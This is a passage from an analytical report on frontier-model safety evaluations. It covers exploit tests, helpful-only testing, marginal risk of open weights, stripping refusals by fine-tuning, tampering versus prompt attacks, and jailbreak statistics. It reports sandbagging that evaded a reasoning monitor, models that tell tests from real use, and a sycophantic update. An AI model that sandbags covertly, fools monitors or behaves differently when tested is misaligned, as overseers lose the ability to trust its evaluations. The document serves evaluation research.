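Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, built a test that shows how far a model's score can be from what a customer can do with it. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash from Firefox 147 and asked it to turn one into an exploit that would read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, or 250 per model, with its default safeguards off. Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 131 trials (52.4%), the older Opus 4.8 in 22, and Mythos 5 in 221.

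All three models worked under the same conditions, so their ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage. Opus 5 clearly writes exploits for this software far more often than Opus 4.8 does. But the models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine in isolation, without the process sandbox that confines an intruder in the real browser, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

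Customers also face safeguards that were off in the test. A probe examines Opus 5's internal activations in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, attacked these safeguards for about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks Anthropic had set, using prompts that probably wouldn't work on other tasks. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. These tasks were different from the Firefox test, so nobody can combine the two sets of results into a probability of a customer getting a working Firefox exploit, but the results suggest this probability would be much lower than 52.4%.

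However, customers can use some of the capabilities Anthropic tested without defeating any safeguard. In another test with safeguards off, models looked for new flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them. Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4% of the targets, almost as many as Mythos 5, but completed only 4 exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic lets everyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, because this helps programmers secure their own work, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want.

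The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early snapshots of Opus 5 on simulated company networks. The model began with a foothold in the network and an objective, and no human defenders responded. It completed an entire attack on one network in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic reports AISI's judgment that the model can attack small organisations with weak security once it has access to their network.

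### Whether helpful-only testing goes far enough

A helpful-only model will comply with a dangerous request, but nobody has trained it to be especially good at the task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate the risks for this reason. He wants them to train versions for particular dangerous tasks, such as designing new biological weapons, and test how capable those versions are. When he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and he could not tell from its public reports whether it had. OpenAI later did something similar when it created maliciously fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing the originals.

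One of Adler's readers had belonged to a team that began planning dangerous-capability tests in 2022. This reader recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. The colleagues replied that they would get to it eventually. A second reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people keep building scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

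For Astra, OpenAI lists prompting and scaffolding among its elicitation methods and calls the results a lower bound, since fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. Adler's complaint therefore still partly applies. It matters most for models that an attacker could train in the same way, because the developer plans to publish the weights, sells fine-tuning or might have the weights stolen. An attacker with only a jailbreak is limited to the general-purpose model.

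Removing refusals also does not stop a model from deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read the reasoning that Astra wrote before each answer. When OpenAI had also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

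AISI tested some abilities that could help a model evade monitors, but did not test whether Astra actually evades them. Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that success rate on problems that would take a person under 4 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI told the model to sandbag in its sandbagging tests, so the results are evidence that it could sandbag, not that it did so in the capability tests. Fine-tuning the model on the task might make sandbagging harder, because it would train the model directly to give correct answers.

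### Results before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report two sets of results, one for a version of the model that refuses nothing and one for the model with its safeguards. They argue that neither set alone is enough to decide how to release a model, and they describe four combinations of the two.

| | The finished model reliably refuses | The finished model often complies |
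|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Tests find dangerous capability** | May be safe through an API; the developer should withhold the weights, guard them against theft and offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

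To show how this works, they tested four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the finished models were willing to answer. They measured compliance with 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, so those scores alone would not have distinguished them, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

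The conclusions depend heavily on the chosen limit. If 60% on the chemistry questions is too high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, and o1 needed well-guarded weights. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models might have been fit to deploy. Bowen and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration.

One objection to testing models both with and without safeguards is that one set of results is enough. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm or because it reliably refuses to, and either argument would suffice if it were sound. Supporters of testing both ways reply that the second set helps the developer plan. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and capability results show what could happen if good safeguards failed. This reply seems stronger for capability results.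 Safeguards may need testing again on the next model anyway, which makes refusal rates on a harmless model less useful, but a developer that relies on refusals has no other way to find out what harm they are preventing.

A survey of company reports in early 2025 found that only OpenAI's account of o1 compared the model with and without safeguards in detail. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, while some models that Meta described as having no guardrails kept refusing requests. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its V3 model. Reporting has improved since then, at least at the two companies that were already doing the most. Anthropic now reports results for both versions in the influence-campaign test, and SecureBio tested two safeguarded configurations of Astra alongside the helpful-only one.

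### Cost, realism and the danger of making the variant

Thorough tests are expensive, and developers don't run all of them on every model. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform with a model's help. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, so the results were unlikely to change its assessment. It also says that exactly where a threshold lies matters less when the protections required above it are already in place. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on having ranked the two models correctly. In biology, Anthropic based that ranking on automated tests, on which the two models scored roughly level, and on a handful of longer experiments.

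Developers also doubt that any short test captures what a model would do in a real laboratory. Anthropic notes that its automated tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive, and that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help from a model. Both problems would make the scores too low. The protein-design trial suggests they can also be too high, since Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on narrow tasks but then failed to finish the project.

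Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a clearer case of inflation. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better on it than Sol. A model that remembers the answers can score above its real ability, so test results are not always a lower bound, even though weak elicitation can make them too low.

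A helpful-only model is also dangerous to keep. Bowen and colleagues accept that a company takes on extra security risk if it makes one purely for testing, and they recommend tight restrictions on access. The extra risk from outside theft may be fairly small, since a thief with the ordinary weights could probably strip out the refusals anyway. However, staff who can send prompts to a model but cannot copy or alter it could not remove the refusals themselves, so a helpful-only version gives them access they would not otherwise have.

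### What governments ask for

The EU's AI Act leaves many details of testing to a Code of Practice. The second draft of the code, which Bowen and colleagues quote, asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safety and security mitigations. It also called for separate evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop these provisions. The Act does not require results both with and without mitigations, but Article 92 lets the authorities evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Bowen and colleagues want governments to require companies to give public safety agencies access to versions without mitigations, under strict security.

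California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but it did not explicitly require test results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for the EU code and a later California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that US federal guidelines on the misuse of AI models, published by NIST, take a marginal-risk approach. This approach considers how much a model adds to what people can do without it, which a high score from a helpful-only model does not show by itself. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model.

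## The view that risk is measured against what is already available

Marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what attackers already have, comes up most often in arguments about open-weight models. This is because publishing the weights settles most of the dispute over who can get an altered version, while people can still disagree about how much that version adds. Anyone who downloads the model can alter it, so the developer has to treat the altered model as the one it is releasing.

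### Full access for every downloader

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why safeguards do not last once the weights are public. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard trained into the weights, so tamper-resistant training can at best make removing safeguards laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

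A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single hosting site. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but it doesn't stop anyone who has kept a copy.

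Skill and hardware still limit what some downloaders can do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so the differences between users matter less than they seem to. But the largest open models take a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from those models to come from well-resourced actors.

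In the illustrative formula from the first section, $a$ (the chance that an attacker gains access) and $f$ (the chance that the remaining safeguards fail) are then both close to 1, and the developer can't lower either later. The risk depends on how much harm the model makes possible and how much of that harm would have happened anyway.

### The case for counting only what a release adds

As a formula, marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

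$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

In the invented example, publishing the weights raised the expected harm from that route to 950 units. If attackers could already do 930 units of harm with models that anyone can download, the release would add 20, and withholding the weights could prevent only those 20.

The best argument for this view is that a release decision is a choice between a world with the model and one without it. A high score on a virology test shows that a model's holder could do harm, but not that the holder could do more harm than before. If attackers use the best tool they can get, a new model that is worse than a free one at every harmful task adds almost no risk, however well it scores. This applies the reasoning of Chen's no-gain argument about Windows administrators to everything attackers can download, instead of to one computer.

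Withholding a model also deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Researchers can study the internals of an open model, which a developer's API rarely allows. Hospitals and companies can run it without sending sensitive data to anyone. Small language communities can adapt it to their needs, and defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Tse and colleagues think the added risk is minimal if an open model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible. In that case, withholding it would sacrifice these benefits for very little reduction in risk.

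The second term, the harm without the release, is the hard one to estimate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Developers could use textbooks, search engines, other open models or closed models as the baseline, and each gives a different estimate of marginal risk.

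### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tried to measure both the absolute and the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is little evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

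The imagined attacker had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it a good deal further.

The researchers removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained a biology version on specialist material and web searching, with extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the area where the model had trailed experts most in early experiments. They trained a cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

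Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three leading open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High level in both fields. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker might get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

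| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
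| Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Worse | Better by a statistically significant margin |

The long-answer test shows how much capability refusals can hide. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in published protocols.

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of their own tests, Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

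Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on the practical-knowledge test, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first. The model card gives results for the release version, but Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier one, which may explain the different order.

The cyber training achieved little. The model's improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional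 set. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code for flaws, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system.

They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The abstract of the version later published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

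### How far the gpt-oss comparison can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other three open models. If OpenAI had fine-tuned Kimi K2 in the same way, gpt-oss would probably have had a smaller lead, or none, which supports OpenAI's conclusion.

The comparison with o3 is less convincing as evidence about marginal risk. Attackers could never download the helpful-only version, so they could reach its abilities only through jailbreaks, which might fail or get them banned. If jailbreaks gave them only some of those abilities, a baseline that includes all of them understates how much risk the release added. The comparison is still useful as evidence about absolute risk, because it shows that the fine-tuned model was mostly weaker than a model OpenAI had placed below High.

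Comparing models one at a time also overlooks that an attacker could use a different model for each step of a project. A new model that leads at one difficult step may therefore add risk even if it is average elsewhere. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the open models in troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, the sort of hands-on problem that might stop a novice. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored below the 36.4% baseline on that task, so the lead may have had little practical value.

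Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small and their agents had only basic tools. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The value of that filtering as a defence depends on whether fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge.

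### What METR checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

METR's task was only to suggest better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR first received a draft of the paper with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, along with details of the training data and transcripts of the tests. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

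Several of them concerned the test of finding errors in published protocols. According to METR, this was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline, so a model's score there could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added the training on protocols with deliberate mistakes. METR had asked for training that matched the test more closely because a model trained on the wrong material might have failed for lack of preparation.

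METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. METR's table lists eight of its 17 recommendations in total as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. Across the three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. OpenAI declined, for example, to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, because it expected little further improvement.

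OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation that it publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the conclusion. On the practical-knowledge test, for example, all the models beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but did not beat the experts' consensus answer (80%), so a model could pass or fail depending on which baseline OpenAI used. The model card also calls the 54% baseline for published protocols a consensus score, while the paper calls it the 80th percentile.

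METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether its criteria for High capability were sound. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those improved weights without paying for the training.

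Zhang argues that developers should write down their assumptions about attackers before they test anything. He would describe an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI described its well-funded attacker, but METR had to ask it to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources. Those attackers may matter more for marginal risk, since a group with a million dollars and a machine-learning team already has more alternatives.

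### Larger models have more to hide

The gpt-oss study covers one model, so it can't show how the effect of removing safeguards changes with model size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. It scored each model in biology by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. The safety gap is how much that score rises when the model's safeguards are removed.

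The gap widened with model size. The original models tended to refuse dangerous requests at every size, which kept their effective capability low. Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, so their effective capability was higher once they complied.

In a hypothetical case, a small model gets 40% of the questions right, a large one gets 80%, and removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The gap is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 for the small model and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for the large one. Anyone who measured only refusals would find the two equally safe. Even a model that guessed at random among four answers would get 25% right and show a gap of 0.225.

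Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could make a model's answers worse, while refusal ablation did not, so an attacker need not accept a weaker model to get a compliant one.

The toolkit doesn't measure marginal risk, because it compares a model with an altered copy of itself. Marginal risk could be almost zero despite a gap of 0.72 if people could already download an equally capable model without safeguards. The finding still means that a developer releasing ever larger models could report the same refusal rate each time while giving attackers more and more capability.

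### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that nobody should publish a model scoring above 80. Developers follow a purely marginal rule and release any model that beats the best existing open model by no more than 3 points. If a new model comes out every two months and each gains the full 3 points, the seventh scores 81. Attackers then have access to a model above the experts' limit after 14 months, although no developer has broken the rule. A rule that capped the total increase at 10 points over the original 60 would have blocked the fourth release, which scores 72.

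Real tests may not detect steps of this size. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored only 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, and Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some of their tests. Each developer could honestly report that its model was about level with the last one. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of modest releases doesn't take open models to High or Critical capability.

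A developer might reply that holding back a model would prevent very little because a competitor will soon publish a similar one. This may be true for each developer alone, but if they all act on it, together they cause the increase in risk that each thinks it can't prevent.

A permanently fixed baseline can become outdated as society adapts. Companies that synthesise DNA may screen orders better, and software makers may fix the flaws that older models could find, so a model that scores 63 in a few years might enable less harm than one that scores 60 does today. Developers could allow for this by keeping an absolute limit alongside the marginal test and reviewing that limit as defences change. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with periodic reviews of whether the threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend.

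### Lower thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Monitoring, blocking and bans reduce a closed model's risk, but publishing the weights removes these controls and exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once.

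Under the framework, developers weigh four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how well society could withstand the harm. They use their judgment to combine them and place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or makes it gradual, perhaps starting with vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

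Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds should be, and the size of the reduction should depend on which version of the model the developer tests. They apply the lower threshold to the capability of the model as released. OpenAI instead fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and compared the result with its usual High threshold. That test already accounts for much of what an attacker could add, so lowering the threshold by the full amount as well would count the same danger twice. Some reduction might still be justified, because a fine-tuning test does not account for the loss of monitoring or the larger number of people with access.

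The framework also recommends less scrutiny of open models that are well below the closed frontier, which is hard to reconcile with its argument for caution. OpenAI classed its closed model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so an open model could be well below Astra and still do serious damage. The framework's fixed red lines would have to catch such a model, because comparison with the frontier might miss it.

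Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the framework's example of a careful release. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This let outsiders look for problems while Z.AI could still act on them.

However, the framework gives no scores from those evaluations. It also doesn't report whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for harm before the release, although it calls such testing necessary. Readers therefore can't tell how close the model came to a threshold or what it added to existing open models. Tse and colleagues themselves complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. Casper and colleagues found similar omissions in other developers' documents, which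 often don't state how much hazardous material the developer removed from the training data.

### The argument that restricting weights misses the target

Supporters of open weights can apply the same counterfactual reasoning to restrictions by asking what people would do if they could not download a model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that many would turn to informal channels or to foreign providers with less oversight. The risk would then move to places where regulators can see less of it.

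Gomes also thinks restricting weights addresses only part of the problem. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from closed models too, if the developer offers fine-tuning as a paid service. In one experiment, researchers removed refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Under European rules, people who modify a model take on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant, and Gomes notes that removing refusals takes far too little computing power to qualify.

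Restrictions would also hurt countries that cannot train large models themselves. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which large companies rent out computing, and that 30 of those countries offer the graphics processors used for AI. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between adapting a published model and sending their data abroad.

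The evidence that restrictions drive activity underground is less direct. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people evading controls, but they don't show that someone seeking help with a weapon could replace a withheld model with an equally capable one, and smuggled chips cannot substitute for unpublished weights.

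His point about fine-tuning services is correct, and the GPT-3.5 experiment shows that the controls on such services can fail. But a company can tighten or withdraw a service that customers misuse, and it has no such control over weights it has published.

Gomes's better argument is that capabilities spread quickly. DeepSeek produced R1 despite American restrictions on chip exports, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. One country's restrictions may therefore only delay the release of a comparable model. A delay of several months could still be valuable, mainly if defenders used it to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

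Gomes would put controls in chips rather than restrict weights. The chips would verify and record what people run on them, which could in principle also cover altered copies of open models. He accepts that older chips and civil liberties concerns are obstacles, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated hardware-based methods on a frontier-scale model.

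## Whether prompts can reach what weight changes reach

When a closed model gives help with a pathogen only after fine-tuning, a security engineer would call the finding unreachable, which assumes that no prompt would elicit the same help. If such a prompt exists, the help seems to require access to the weights only because nobody has found the prompt yet, and anyone with a chat account is a potential attacker.

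The risk from prompting depends on whether a prompt can draw out help that it doesn't already contain, and whether an attacker could find that prompt with realistic effort. A user can get a model to output almost anything, including a dangerous document, by pasting it in and asking the model to repeat it, but the user learns nothing that way. Nobody can rule out a harmful prompt by trying them all, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

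### Prompts and tampering on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried both kinds of attack on the same models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. They aimed to remove knowledge of dual-use biology, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They saved eight versions of the model while training with each method, then added a single model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

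Five of their attacks changed only the prompt text. Two used the model's gradients to search for effective strings, one searched using the probabilities the model assigned to strings, and one had a second language model write and revise the text. The researchers wrote the fifth prompt by hand. Each attack had to work across many questions, so that a higher score would reflect the model's knowledge rather than a trick for forcing one answer.

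The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two shifted its internal activations, and one deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least. The remaining three fine-tuned it. One of these used unrelated Wikipedia text, and two used biology papers, one training all the weights and the other only a small set of added ones.

To pick the best version from each method, Che and colleagues used a score that rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises lost general ability:

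$$\text{unlearning score} = \frac{\text{drop in biology} - \text{drop in general ability}}{\text{original biology score} - \text{score from guessing}}$$

The original model got 70% on the biology test, 45 points above guessing. Representation Rerouting, the most successful method, lowered the biology score by 44 points and general ability by about 1 point, so its unlearning score was 43/45, or 0.96.

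The last column of the table below shows the gain from the best prompt attack as a share of the gain from the best tampering attack. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Prompt gain as a share of tampering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% |
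| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 26% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 3% |
| Random Misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 22% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 5% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 13% |

Prompts always recovered less than a third of what tampering recovered. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most robust defense, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

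Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then ran its own prompt attack, which the researchers outside AISI could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

Che and colleagues say that 16 training steps and 128 examples were enough for fine-tuning, although their appendix lists some runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. A single step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The automated prompt searches needed hundreds or thousands of passes through the model and achieved much less.

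### What a tampering result implies about prompts

If fine-tuning is nearly always at least as powerful as prompting, a model that resists serious tampering will probably resist prompts too, but one that yields to tampering may still resist prompts. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge in models treated with Representation Rerouting and Erasure of Language Memory, raising their scores to 66% and 71%. Prompting raised scores by 2 points for the first and 14 for the second, a difference nobody could have predicted from the fine-tuning scores.

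A developer can therefore use a failed tampering attempt as evidence that customers won't get the behaviour. A successful attempt shows what a thief or a downloader could get, but not whether a customer could get it through prompts. This supports the evaluators' practice of testing altered models and the security engineer's reluctance to treat every result as a flaw in the public product.

The first inference requires a serious attempt at tampering, since weak fine-tuning can fail for lack of data or skill, and some researchers have built models whose hidden capabilities resist fine-tuning. It is also an empirical pattern with exceptions. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the five prompt attacks on the eight models trained to refuse harmful requests, but not on the ninth, which its maker had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning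 also generally did not beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. The tampering tests used single questions, so they did not give an upper limit on what a longer conversation could achieve.

Some milder forms of tampering were better at predicting which models prompts would break. Models more vulnerable to activation changes, pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. For AISI's private attack, only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text showed a clear relationship with its success. Che and colleagues also used the results of some attacks to predict how well the best prompt attack would do on each model. When they used four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Including them did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

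That improvement is modest, and Che and colleagues think it understates the value of tampering tests. Their prompt attacks were so similar that results from one predicted the others well, whereas a new attack in the real world might be quite different. This is plausible, but tampering tests might also fail to predict a very different prompt attack. Their results also carried over poorly to another biology test from AISI, and all their models derive from one small model released in 2024.

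### Why prompt testing gives only a lower bound

Testers who find a harmful answer know that the model can give one. Testers who find nothing know only that their own prompts failed. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the defence holds through $n$ tries is

$$P(\text{holds}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a jailbreak works once in ten thousand tries, so $p$ is 0.01%. A tester who makes 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of seeing no success. But if an attacker makes 10,000 tries, the defence holds with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success.

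A test in which no attack succeeds also does not rule out a much higher success rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, a tester would still see no successes in 1,000 tries about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 10,000 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed.

Real tries are not independent. The formula can overstate the attacker's chances if they repeat a prompt that the model reliably refuses, and it understates them if the attacker learns from each refusal. The developer can limit $n$ by closing accounts. With $p$ at 0.01%, a ban after 100 tries leaves one attacker with only a 1% chance, but if a hundred attackers each make 100 tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

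What prompts can elicit depends heavily on how hard the tester searches. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. Fixed tricks nearly all failed, so a tester who ran only those would have thought both models almost unbreakable. An adaptive search, which changed its approach in response to the model's answers, succeeded on roughly 6% to 12% of the aims, depending on the model.

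Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that multi-turn conversations also changed which closed models looked safest. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, but their advice not to rely on single-prompt success rates fits the other evidence. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not continue after release.

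### Astra's results by attacker budget

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports two tests of jailbreak resistance, both run without the production classifiers. In the simpler one, OpenAI replays a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

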